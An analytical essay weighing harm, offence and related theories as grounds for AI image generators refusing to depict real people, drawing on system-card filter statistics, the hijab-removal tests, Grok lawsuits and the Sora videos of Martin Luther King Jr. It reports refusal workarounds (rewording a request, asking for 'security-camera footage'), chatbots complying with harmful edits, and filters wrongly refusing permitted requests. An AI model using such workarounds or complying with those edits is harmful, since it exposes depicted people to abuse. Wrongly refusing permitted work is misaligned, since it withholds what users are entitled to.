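# Which Theory of Harm Should Guide AI Refusals to Depict Real People

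## What it means for a model to refuse a picture of a real person

An image generator is an AI system that makes a new picture from a written description (the prompt), an uploaded photograph, or both. A video generator does the same for video and often adds sound. Current systems can produce pictures of real people that pass for photographs. Such a picture is a deepfake when it shows someone doing or saying something they did not do or say. The companies that offer these systems have to decide which requests to refuse. Here, a refusal means that a model or one of the filters around it declines to produce all or part of a requested depiction.

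These decisions affect many people. Users of OpenAI's tools, including ChatGPT, now make 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Companies also make different decisions. *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises tests the *Guardian* published in October 2026, in which it asked four chatbots to take the hijab off a woman in a picture. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok complied. Google's Gemini first declined, saying it could not alter a real person's appearance without their consent, but removed the hijab when the tester reworded the request and asked for the woman to look more "western". Anthropic's Claude, which has no image editor, replied that it would not make such an edit. Gemini's reason did not fit the case, because the picture was AI-generated and there was no real woman whose consent could matter.

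### Three ways to depict a person

When a user asks for someone by name, the model relies on what it learned in training. This works for people whose pictures are all over the internet, but a neighbour's name will usually produce a stranger's face. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports that the company's image generator could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. (A system card is a company's own report on how it tested and safeguarded a model.) ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was trained on information up to December 2025, so it cannot accurately draw people who became known later unless it searches the web, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Users do not always need a name, since OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of that generator sometimes produced recognisable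 celebrities from a phrase like "a famous pop-star".

A model that edits uploaded photographs can depict anyone the user has a photo of, not only famous people. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users discovered in January 2026 that Grok would make sexualised images of real people from ordinary photos posted online. Companies are also competing to make editing more faithful. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that better preserves the subjects of reference photos. This helps someone restoring a family portrait, but it also makes a false picture of a colleague more convincing.

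The user can also ask for an obviously unreal style, such as a cartoon, caricature or oil painting. This removes most of the risk that people will take the picture for a record of an event, but they may still recognise the person in it, and the picture may still humiliate its subject or use them against their will. Makers have not always exempted such pictures. When a test prompt asked DALL·E 3 for a "masterful digital painting" of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey, OpenAI's system rewrote the prompt to ask for "a professional basketball player". Style can also make a picture more believable. OpenAI's red teamers, outside testers who try to defeat a system's safeguards, found that asking for grainy security-camera footage could get round refusals and make invented scenes look credible.

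### Where a refusal can happen

In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes checks at three points.

1. **The request.** Before the request reaches the image model, classifiers (models that sort material into permitted and forbidden) assess it. If they judge that it breaks policy, the system refuses and the image model never starts work.
2. **The inputs.** Once a request has got through to the image system, a separate monitoring model examines all the text and every uploaded image. It stops generation if any of this material breaks policy.
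3. **The output.** The same monitor inspects the finished picture before the user sees it, and withholds it if it breaks policy.

A filter that checks a prompt and a photograph separately can miss a harmful edit, because each may look innocent on its own. A portrait of a clothed woman is harmless, and so is an instruction to change an outfit to swimwear when the photograph shows a shop mannequin. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts, meant to find malicious edits.

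OpenAI tested the April system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images of every kind, from violence to sexual content. In the standard mode the model made 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them (22%) broke policy. The check on the prompt would have caught 529 of those and the check on images 598. Together they would have caught 658, leaving 27 to reach the user. In the slower "thinking" mode, the model reasons and uses tools before it draws. Only 464 of its 6,944 images (6.7%) broke policy, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. This is a partial refusal, since the user receives an image but not the one they asked for. The checks caught a smaller share of the bad images in this mode (87.5%, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode), but about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes.

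These percentages measure how well the system follows OpenAI's policy, not whether the policy forbids the right images. They also give little information about pictures of real people in particular. The September results are broken down by category, but OpenAI groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to trick the model. In that group, 1.64% of the test prompts sent to the larger of the two new models produced a forbidden image that the system would have shown.

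Extra checks also block pictures that the policy allows. In tests built from red teamers' conversations in 2025, the prompt and output filters alone avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and wrongful refusals 94.1% of the time. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled everyday use, the second figure fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The users whom an extra check wrongly refuses are mostly those whose permitted requests resemble forbidden ones, probably including satirists.

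In 2023 OpenAI used much the same methods to enforce a much broader rule. It tried to keep public figures out of DALL·E 3's pictures by blocking a list of names, having ChatGPT remove names from prompts, and running a classifier that looked for famous faces in the output. The company tested 500 prompts from early users that were likely to yield public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure, and the rest, a little over a third, produced a picture without one. In March 2025 OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures as such and let those who objected opt out. This was part of what Joanne Jang, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, called a shift from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. The company had changed its mind about which pictures were worth stopping, a choice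 that needs a reason because the filters had not become worse at finding famous faces.

### Four grounds for refusing

On the harm account, a maker should refuse a depiction that would set back someone's interests and wrong them, for instance by causing an innocent person to lose their job. The victim may be the person in the picture or someone the picture deceives.

On the offence account, a maker should refuse a depiction that would wrongfully cause disgust, shame, outrage or a similar state of mind, even if it damages nobody's interests. One kind of offence, called profound offence, is what people feel just from knowing that such a picture exists.

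On the dignity account, a maker should refuse a depiction that degrades a person or treats them merely as material for someone else's purposes. Such treatment is wrong in itself, even if the person never finds out and suffers no loss.

According to the control account, each person has an interest in deciding what others do with their face, body and voice, and a maker should refuse to depict someone who has not agreed. Under this account, even a flattering picture that leaves its subject no worse off can be a bare wronging, which is a wrong that does no damage.

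### The four test requests

Four requests serve to compare the accounts.

1. A user uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a picture of the colleague in underwear, "only for me".
2. A user asks for a realistic advertisement showing a friend who, the user says, has agreed to appear in it.
3. A user asks for a news-style photograph of a sitting president being arrested.
4. A user asks for a realistic video of an election candidate giving an absurd speech, labelled as parody.

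The colleague in request 1 is a private individual, and the user promises to show the picture to nobody. Sturino distinguishes between making a picture and publishing it in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, a philosophical article about which deepfakes violate someone's rights. Sturino cites a Quebec case, *Aubry v Éditions Vice-Versa*, under which a photographer may photograph a person in a public place without consent but may not publish the photograph without it. Sturino leaves open whether the same distinction applies to a deepfake made purely for personal use.

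The answer to Request 2 depends on consent, and the model has only the user's word for that. Users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, could upload images of people once they had attested that those people consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (March 2026).

A sitting president has power and a public role, and the faked arrest in request 3 could mislead an electorate. Makers do not reliably refuse political fakes. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated tests from the spring on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, and found real safety improvements at only one company.

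The candidate in request 4 is also a public figure, but the user wants the audience to know that the speech is invented. The speech's absurdity and the video's label both help make that clear. However, the video is still realistic, and a ten-second clip copied from it may not include the label.

Every account rules out sexual depictions of children, so they play no part in the comparison.

### Criminal law, refusal and complicity

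Much of the vocabulary for comparing these accounts comes from philosophers who were asking when the state may use force. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* that society may exercise power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. Sturino, who argues within this tradition, notes that a cruel remark or an affair can cause real pain without justifying state intervention. Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher whose definition of harm this report uses, added that some offence is serious enough to justify prohibition, but Sturino rejects that addition. There are reasons to doubt that the outcome of this dispute applies directly to image models, so a maker who refuses images that fall short of harm may not be overstepping.

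A user whose request is refused pays no fine, gets no criminal record, and can still draw the picture by hand or try other software. Criminal law needs a high bar because it threatens people with force. A private company that declines to help seems to need much less justification, just as a portrait painter may turn down a commission out of distaste. Sturino also treats companies' own rules separately from arguments about rights, and gives the example of Reddit, which closed a community devoted to pornographic deepfakes in 2018. But Mill was concerned with more than statutes. L. W. Sumner, whom Sturino quotes, describes harm to others as a necessary condition for "social interference with an activity", and a company's rules can interfere with what people do even though they carry no penalty.

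Complicity gives the maker of an image model a further reason to refuse. A legislator considers whether to stop one person from wronging another, while the company has to consider whether its own system should carry out the act. Complicity means knowingly contributing to somebody else's wrong. An image model contributes a great deal, since the user supplies only a sentence and perhaps a snapshot. The company, unlike a pencil manufacturer, can also know what it is helping to make, because its filters screen the description beforehand and can check the picture afterwards. It can therefore refuse to make a picture without holding that the request should be a crime, just as a person can refuse to help write a cruel letter without thinking that anyone should go to prison for sending it.

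xAI has taken the opposing view to court. In August 2026 the company sued an Arkansas photographer accused of using Grok to make sexual images of minors from client photographs, and argued that the photographer bears full legal responsibility for them, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). Virginia and Oregon have since sued over Grok from the other direction. Both allege that the companies behind it misled consumers about its safeguards, and Oregon adds that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. Neither state's case has reached a decision. A victory for xAI would settle who is liable in law, but it would not show that the maker had no moral reason to refuse. Responsibility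 is not a fixed quantity that one party uses up: two people who carry out a burglary together are each fully answerable for it.

The complicity argument depends on what the maker knows. In request 1, the user says what the picture will show and gives no sign that the colleague has agreed. Nothing in request 2 looks wrong, and if the user is lying about the friend's consent, the maker is more like someone deceived by a customer than an accomplice.

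The painter's freedom to refuse is tolerable partly because there are other painters. But when a handful of companies supply the tools that most people use, one company's policy applies to millions of users without any vote in a legislature. If all of these companies declined to depict politicians in compromising scenes, much political comedy would disappear, as surely as if a law had banned it. This is a reason to hold large makers to something like Mill's standard after all, at least where political expression is at stake.

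The strength of the worry about censorship depends on whether AI companies refuse the same things, and at present they do not. Different chatbots gave different answers to the hijab request, and a user whom one company turns away can often go to another. Sturino expects that a niche market could keep supplying pornographic deepfakes of celebrities even if every mainstream platform rejected them. But the easier it is to go elsewhere, the less harm any single refusal prevents, so the availability of alternatives weakens one of the main reasons for refusing as well as the worry about censorship. The argument from complicity still holds, because a company that refuses takes no part in the wrong even if someone else commits it.

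The balance therefore differs between requests. Refusing request 1 takes almost nothing from public debate, and a company that granted it would be making the picture knowingly, so reasons too weak to support a criminal law may be strong enough to justify refusing. Requests 3 and 4 concern people who hold or seek power, and if a few large companies all refused such requests, they could do real damage to political speech. A company needs reasons closer in strength to those a legislator would need before it refuses them.

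## Refusing to prevent harm

In the liberal tradition, a legislator who wants to ban a kind of picture must show that such pictures do harm. Under the harm account, the makers of image models must meet the same test before refusing a picture, so they should let their models produce any harmless picture, however tasteless.

### Mill's principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill presents "one very simple principle", that using power against a person's will is justified only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not enough, and neither is other people's opinion that acting differently would be wise or right. Mill meant the principle to limit both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion".

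Later in the book, Mill narrows the idea of harm. People must not injure one another's interests, "or rather certain interests", which the law or a tacit understanding ought to treat as rights. He thinks public opinion, but not the law, may punish conduct that hurts others or shows too little regard for their welfare without violating any right. A company's refusal is more like public disapproval than legal punishment, so even a company that followed Mill closely could refuse to make a cruel but lawful picture of a classmate.

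Mill held that damage to others does not always justify interference. Someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession or does well in a competitive examination gains from the disappointment of rivals, but Mill thought society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. The same distinction applies to photographs of a politician taking a bribe. A genuine photograph and a fabricated one could do the same damage and lose the politician an election, but that damage is no reason to suppress the genuine photograph, because only the fabricated one does it by fraud.

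Feinberg's version of the principle is more modest. According to the philosopher Joseph Bowen, Feinberg holds that preventing harm to others is always a reason for a criminal law. Other reasons may also count, which is how Feinberg could add preventing serious offence, and the reasons against a law may still outweigh those for it.

### Setbacks and wrongs

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, an essay that preceded his main book on the subject, Feinberg defines an interest as a stake, meaning that people have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in things almost any plan of life requires, such as health and enough money. Others are in long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. Wanting something badly does not by itself create an interest. Football fans who have not bet on a match may badly want their team to win, but if it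 loses, they are usually disappointed rather than harmed.

Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) says that an act harms someone, in the sense that matters for the law, if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them.

Feinberg judges whether an act has set an interest back by comparing the state of the interest after the act with the state it would have been in without the act, rather than with its state before the act. Suppose a teacher is about to become head of department when a pupil circulates a fake video in which the teacher appears drunk in class, and the school appoints someone else. The teacher has the same job and salary as last month, but would have been promoted without the video, so the video has set the teacher's interests back. If the school had already chosen the other candidate, the video did not cause the teacher to miss the promotion, although it may have done other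 damage.

This baseline gives odd results when several people do the same thing. Suppose two pupils each circulate a fake video, and either one alone would have lost the teacher the promotion. Removing one video would not have saved the promotion, so neither video, judged on its own, left the teacher worse off. The same problem arises whenever an image maker refuses a user who can get the picture elsewhere. It helps to distinguish the harm a picture does, compared with a world in which nobody makes it, from the harm a refusal prevents, which may be none.

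Feinberg counts a setback to someone's interests as a harm only if it also wrongs them, because people constantly set back one another's interests without wronging anyone. For example, an honest review may close a restaurant. Consent can also keep a setback from being a wrong. Mill left to individual liberty whatever affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". If an actor agrees to appear in an embarrassing advertisement and then loses work, the actor has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged them.

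Applying the harm account therefore requires a theory of rights. Suppose someone uses AI to copy a comedian's voice, has it perform new jokes, and draws audiences away from the comedian. A rival with better jokes could set back the same interest by the same amount without wronging anyone. Whether the AI copy does harm in Feinberg's sense depends on whether the comedian has a right over the voice, which lost ticket sales cannot settle. *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a discussion of Mill on the Victorian Web, argues that once harm covers more than bodily injury, it is hard to limit the concept without being arbitrary or relying on highly disputable values. Preventing harm is not a neutral policy for a company, because it requires more than predicting consequences. Two companies could agree on every prediction and still disagree about which pictures do harm, because they disagreed about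 what people have a right to.

### Weighing the risk

When a request arrives, nobody has been harmed yet, so the maker has to judge a risk. *Harm to Others* offers guidance to legislators in the same position. The graver a possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify interference, and a very probable harm can justify interference even if it is fairly small. The legislator weighs this risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person who wants to engage in it and to everyone else. The more valuable the conduct, the greater the risk it is reasonable to accept.

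The maker of an image model usually cannot tell one user's intentions from another's, so it has to apply this guidance to whole groups of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask for a sexual picture of an acquaintance go on to share it. For every 1,000 users, allowing these pictures would create 20 victims, some of whom may suffer for years, while the users gain little more than private enjoyment. Now suppose that 20 of every 1,000 realistic political parodies mislead somebody for an afternoon. The probability is the same, but the harm is much smaller and the users are taking part in political argument, so accepting the risk is reasonable.

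Scale also matters, because a large company can expect even rare harms to happen regularly. OpenAI reports an output of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a harm that occurs once in every million images would occur 4,000 times a week. The benefits also grow with the number of images, so scale alone does not decide whether to refuse.

Mill considered a similar problem, the sale of poisons. He thought a ban would be right if people bought poison only to commit murder, but poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. He rejected even requiring a medical certificate from every buyer, because that would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the stated purpose. These would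 barely hinder honest buyers but would make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection.

An image maker can take comparable steps, such as keeping a record of which account made which picture. This may deter a user who fears being caught, but it does little for a victim once a picture has spread. Mill also allowed a private person to step in when someone is evidently preparing a crime, which would cover a user who mentions that a picture is for blackmail. But he warned that almost any liberty can fairly be described as making some offence easier, so imagining a way for a picture to do harm is not a good enough reason to refuse it.

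### Harms to the subject, to viewers and to society

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, sort the harms of AI-generated likenesses into seven categories and separate the harms of generating a likeness from those of distributing it. Most of the harms arise from distribution, although some sexual harms arise as soon as the system generates the likeness. This makes the harm account difficult to apply, because a maker's filters work at the moment of generation, when the maker has to guess what the user will do next.

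Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, groups harms by who suffers them: the person depicted, the public, and related parties. This grouping fits Feinberg's definition well, because he defines harm as a setback to somebody's interests.

*Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), a philosophical article about why deepfakes are wrong, draws on the legal scholars Chesney and Citron to list ways the person depicted can suffer, including exploitation, blackmail, intimidation and false portrayals of what they have said or endorsed. The results can include financial extortion, damage to reputation and serious psychological harm.

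Not all distress counts as harm, however. Feinberg points out that people are often disappointed or frustrated without being harmed, and the same seems true of brief embarrassment at a silly picture. Distress that stops someone from sleeping or working does harm them, because it sets back their interests in health and livelihood.

Damage to reputation does not depend on the victim's feelings. Feinberg imagines someone libelling him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, so that they scorn him although he never finds out. He holds that this harms him because he has an interest in his good name as well as in avoiding hurt feelings. A fake that circulates in a group chat can likewise harm a person who never hears of it. Feinberg extends the argument to the dead, whose interest in a good name can outlast them. His example is an enemy who forges documents to prove that a dead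 man was an adulterer and a plagiarist. A deepfake could be used the same way.

Lost work is the easiest harm to measure. *Digital Replicas, Part I*, by the American policy group Public Knowledge, divides the harms of AI replicas into commercial, dignitary and democratic, and counts the threat that replicas will take people's work as commercial. The dignitary category only partly fits Feinberg's account. A degrading picture that sets back none of its subject's interests does no harm in his sense, so any objection to it has to rest on another ground.

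Related parties suffer harm only if they have a stake of their own. Feinberg argues that loving parents have such a stake in their child's well-being, so whoever harms the child also harms them. A stranger who sees a cruel fake of the child and feels sorry for the family has no such stake, so the fake does not harm the stranger.

Viewers may believe something false. Kirkpatrick calls this an epistemic harm, meaning damage to someone's position as a knower, and notes that it does not necessarily make a person's life go worse. For example, a viewer who believes for an hour that a film star has dyed their hair loses nothing that matters to them. On the harm account, a false belief is a reason to refuse only if it causes a serious loss, or at least creates a serious risk of one, as when a fake video of a relative leads someone to send money to a scammer.

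The possible harm to society is a general loss of trust in recordings. Kirkpatrick cites the philosopher Regina Rini, who describes recordings as an "epistemic backstop". They correct false testimony, and people who know that a recording may exist have less reason to lie. Deepfakes weaken both effects. As Don Fallis has argued, they can also leave people with fewer true beliefs, because viewers begin to doubt genuine recordings. Kirkpatrick acknowledges that other philosophers think these fears are overstated.

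Even if the fears are justified, it is hard to blame any one picture for a loss of trust that millions of pictures cause together. For Mill, an act left the sphere of liberty when it posed "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public, and a single fake of a politician on holiday hardly does that. Mill's test suits a company's policy better than a single picture, because a policy governs enough pictures to make a noticeable difference.

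The harm account can also explain why some deepfakes are acceptable. Kirkpatrick gives the example of a deepfake made to teach people about manipulated video, in which the audience learns that the footage is false. If someone later clips the video and passes it off as real, Kirkpatrick holds that distributing the clip is wrong, but making the original was not. This argument defends the teacher well, but it defends a company less well, because a company can foresee that people will clip some of the videos its users make and must count that as part of the risk.

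### If everyone assumed that pictures were fake

Some people argue that these harms will mostly disappear without any refusals. A fake damages someone's reputation only if people believe it. As convincing fakes become common, people will stop treating pictures as evidence, and they will infer no more about someone from a fake sex video than from a rude drawing. Victims of genuine leaks might even benefit, since they could dismiss the footage as AI-generated.

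The argument has some force against reputational harm, but several other harms do not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. A pupil whose classmates pass round a fake nude may feel humiliated even though they all know it is fake. A harasser can use an obvious fake to frighten someone or drive them off a website. An extortionist needs only a victim who dreads having the picture seen, whether or not it would fool viewers.

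The cure would also cause harm. If people assumed that every picture was fake, they would discount genuine footage of police violence, and a politician filmed taking a bribe could deny it more easily. Rini worries about losing recordings as a backstop in this way. The victim of a genuine leak could deny it more easily too, but only because everybody had lost a source of evidence.

Also, people will not all become sceptical of pictures at once, and those who still trust them can do serious damage to someone in the meantime. A teacher who loses a job over a fake picture this year is not helped if school boards become more sceptical later.

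### The four test requests

The harm account supports refusing Request 1, for a picture of a colleague in underwear, because making the picture could cause serious harm and has little value. The user promises to keep it private, but the maker cannot enforce the promise, and some of the many users who make such a promise will break it.

The answer to request 2, for an advertisement showing a friend, depends on whether the friend has really agreed. If so, the advertisement does not wrong them even if it turns out badly. If not, it could embarrass them or suggest an endorsement they would never give, although the damage would usually be modest and repairable. The advertisement has ordinary commercial value, and nothing in the request suggests a lie. On this account, the AI should probably grant the request and keep a record, much as Mill's seller of poisons would.

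The fake photograph of a president's arrest in request 3 mainly threatens viewers and the public. On a quiet day, live coverage of the president at work would soon expose it. In the last hours before polls close, or during unrest, it could change how people vote or send them into the streets. Criticism of a president is very valuable, but this picture gets much of its effect by passing for news, and the user could make the same criticism with an obvious cartoon. On the harm account, it is therefore attractive for the maker to refuse only the news-style photograph and offer a version that nobody would mistake for a real photograph.

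The parody in request 4 has the same political value and is less likely to deceive, because it is absurd and labeled. If voters turn against the candidate because they find the parody apt, the candidate suffers a setback but is not wronged. The account supports making the video.

### Öhman's secret image

Kirkpatrick argues against the harm account using a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman that removes the risk from request 1. A woman, A, posts pictures and videos of herself online, and another person, B, uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that nobody except B, not even A, can ever see the deepfake or learn that it exists. Öhman expects most people to judge that B has still done something wrong.

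The objection to the harm account runs as follows.

1. B wrongs A by making the deepfake.
2. B's making the deepfake harms nobody.
3. If someone can commit a wrong without harming anybody, then harm does not explain every wrong.

It follows that an act can wrong someone without harming them. A maker that refused only to prevent harm would sometimes help its users commit such wrongs.

Kirkpatrick compares B to a trespasser who walks across someone's land and damages nothing. The owner has suffered a bare wronging, a wrong without any loss. In defence of premise 2, Kirkpatrick considers the suggestion that B harms A by coming to see her as a sexual object. That may well wrong her, but it doesn't affect her health, her work or anything else in her life. Kirkpatrick also describes a version in which a lottery program picks the victim from public photographs and B never meets her or learns who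 she is. B then has no particular attitude towards A that could harm her.

The most practical reply is that real files leak. People lose their phones, and a user who is discreet today may be angry with the same colleague next year. No company can offer Öhman's guarantee, so nearly every picture of this kind that people make will be wrong on the harm account. Some philosophers would go further and treat exposing a person to risk as a harm in itself, a possibility Bowen discusses. But the risk of leaks cannot fully explain what B does wrong. If it did, B's conduct would become more acceptable as B's security improved, and a user with a well-encrypted laptop would have done little wrong.

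Öhman answers that the practice harms women as a group. Pornographic deepfakes mostly depict women, and he argues that they belong to a larger system that reduces women to sexual objects. This is why it can seem worse to make one of a famous actress than of a male politician, even if nobody will ever see either. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why the wrong is so serious in most real cases, but doubts that it explains the wrong itself. He suspects that most people would still think B had wronged A if A were a rich, white, heterosexual man.

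A picture that only B can see cannot influence anyone else's view of women, so any harm to women as a group has to come through B's own attitudes or the demand B adds to the market. The group argument works better against a company than against B, because the company's policy would be public even if each picture stayed secret. If a popular service openly allowed private sexual pictures of acquaintances, every woman in an office would know that any of her colleagues might have made one of her. That knowledge could affect how safe she felt at work, even if none of them had done so.

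Other defenders of the harm account reject premise 1. Most people think that B may have a private sexual fantasy about A, and a picture that only B can see seems much like one. On this view, people condemn B because they are used to files leaking and do not fully accept the guarantee. Kirkpatrick replies that a fantasy stays inside B's mind, while a deepfake takes A's identifying features as raw material. But Kirkpatrick also admits that the intuition is weaker here than when someone rapes an unconscious person and leaves no injury or memory, which almost everyone agrees is a grave wrong. With readers who do not share the intuition about B, Kirkpatrick concedes "a genuine intuition stalemate". The lottery version seems to weaken the intuition further, which suggests that B's attitude to A is at least part of what troubles people in the original case.

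A defender could instead reject premise 2 by counting more things as interests. Feinberg does this for trespass in *Harm and Self-Interest*, where he says that someone who takes one unobserved step inside a landowner's gates invades an interest in exclusive possession, although he grants that people may doubt whether such an interest is rational. If A has a similar interest in the exclusive use of her likeness, then B has harmed her after all. Bariach and colleagues may need a similar idea to support their claim that sexual harms occur at the moment of generation, at least where the picture stays secret. Feinberg's example of the unknown libel helps less, because hundreds of people think worse of the libeled person, while only B knows about the picture of A.

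Widening the list of interests saves the harm account but makes it much closer to the control account. B has set back only A's say over her own image, which the control account already protects, so calling its loss a harm adds nothing to the explanation. The flattering picture of a friend would also count as a harm whenever the friend had not agreed to it. The harm account would then no longer permit many of the pictures that it had allowed and the control account forbids.

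A follower of Feinberg could also accept the argument's conclusion, since Feinberg never held that all wrongs are harms. The college course notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law* summarise his view that what he called free-floating evils count, but not enough to outweigh the value of autonomy. The secret picture seems a stronger case for interference than a free-floating evil, which leaves nobody with a complaint, because A would have a complaint against B if she knew what B had done. Even so, Feinberg could consistently say that B wrongs A but that the state should not imprison B for it.

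An image maker has less reason to stop there. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* emphasises that Feinberg limited his principles to the criminal law, where conviction brings public condemnation and usually a serious penalty. He thought this coercion differed in kind even from a tax. A refusal involves no such coercion, so the wrong to A could justify one even if the company could guarantee that the picture would never leave B's device.

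## Refusing to prevent offence

People often object to a tasteless picture because they find it disgusting or insulting and do not want to see it, without claiming that anyone will lose a job or reputation over it. Under the harm account, an image maker has no reason to refuse such a picture. Feinberg thought that even the criminal law should sometimes act on such complaints, and *Offense to Others*, the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (Feinberg, 1988), sets out when.

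### Feinberg's offence principle

According to the offence principle, there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably prevent serious offence to other people and is probably necessary to do so. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) lists the states of mind that Feinberg means by offence, including disgust, shock, embarrassment and affront to a person's beliefs. Feinberg does not count them as harms because they usually pass. He says they leave us "as whole and undamaged as we were before" (quoted in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch, 2002).

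To show why offence might still matter to the law, Feinberg asks readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit, perform sex acts with an animal or mutilate a corpse. The rider can think of nothing else, and cannot get off without missing the appointment. Feinberg compares the experience to a nuisance, such as a foul smell or a piercing noise, which may damage nothing but takes over people's attention and makes it harder for them to go about their business. The offence principle therefore also protects the liberty of those who would have to put up with the conduct.

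A picture on a user's own screen differs from the scene on the bus because the only person certain to see it is the one who asked for it. The picture becomes a nuisance if the user posts it or sends it to someone who does not want it.

### Weighing offence against conduct

Feinberg does not let legislators ban whatever upsets people. They must first judge how serious the offence is:

- How intense is the reaction, how long does it last, and how many people would share it?
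- How easily can people avoid the conduct? A film in an adult cinema offends less seriously than the same film on a billboard.
- Did the offended people knowingly risk it, for instance out of curiosity?
- Does the reaction depend on an unusual sensitivity? If so, it counts for less.

They then judge how reasonable the conduct is:

- How important is it to the person doing it?
- What is its value to society? Feinberg always gives some weight here to the free expression of opinion.
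- Could the person do the same thing at another time or place, where it would offend fewer people?
- Does the person act out of malice?
- Where does the conduct happen, and do people expect such things there?

Legislators have to weigh the two sides by judgement, since the procedure does not produce a score. They should prohibit the conduct only if the balance strongly favours prohibition.

Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of a decomposing body. A forensic scientist might show it in a lecture to students who know what is coming, while a bully might send it to a classmate whose mother has just died. Feinberg's procedure clearly permits the first use and rules out the second. However, both users may enter the same prompt, and the image generator cannot detect the audience or the motive.

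The principle also requires a prohibition to be necessary. A company that runs the feed where people post their pictures can often prevent offence without refusing to make a picture, by adding a warning or keeping the picture out of the feed. Refusal is easier to justify when the picture would offend almost any likely audience and the company cannot control where it goes.

### Profound offence

Some acts upset people who never witness them. *A Grave Offence*, a paper on corpse desecration and the criminal law, opens with the case of Habiba Mohammed, a Muslim woman whose body was found covered in rashers of bacon in a hospital morgue in January 2003. Feinberg thinks nuisance law is a poor model for such profound offence, since people can't get away from the knowledge of an act as they can from a bad smell.

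Feinberg nevertheless doubted that offence at the bare knowledge of an act could justify prohibiting it. Privacy counts in the act's favour, because someone who acts behind closed doors has already chosen the place where it will bother the fewest people. In addition, people who are outraged merely to know of an act usually believe that it is wrong for reasons other than their own distress. Their outrage depends on that belief, so they object to the act without being its victims.

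Legal moralism holds that immorality can justify punishment even when an act neither harms nor offends anyone. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg contrasts it with liberalism, which allows criminal prohibitions only to prevent harm or offence to others. When a law bans harmless acts that nobody witnesses, its supporters may appeal to people's outrage at the bare thought of the act. But since that outrage depends on a belief that the act is immoral, they may be relying on legal moralism while calling it offence. Still, Simester and von Hirsch point out that, on Feinberg's test, a private act could be prohibited if enough people were sufficiently upset by "the very thought" of it.

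A relative's reaction can be more personal than a stranger's. A widow who learns that somebody has mutilated her husband's body is more than a bystander with a moral opinion, and so is someone who sees what others have done with a dead parent's face and voice.

### The Martin Luther King Jr. videos

OpenAI launched an app for its Sora 2 video generator on September 30, 2025, with the post *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users could make videos and share them in a social feed. Living people could record their face and voice and decide who else could use them, but OpenAI's rules on likeness did not cover dead celebrities and "historical figures", according to *Dream machine* (2026). Users soon made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others.

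Within three weeks, realistic videos of King saying crude and racist things had spread across social media, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Others showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes one of him swearing during a famous speech.

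Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, Bernice King, asked people to stop the AI videos of her father. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that she wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". She added that her father had not been an elected official and that many states let estates control a dead person's likeness. Zelda Williams, the actor Robin Williams's daughter, had already asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and said they were not what he would want.

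In a joint statement with King's estate on October 16, OpenAI said it had paused all depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. It acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people, but said that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses. Other estates and authorised representatives could also ask for an exclusion. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* notes that the company acted only after the estate's request. Under the new arrangement, families still had to find the videos and complain.

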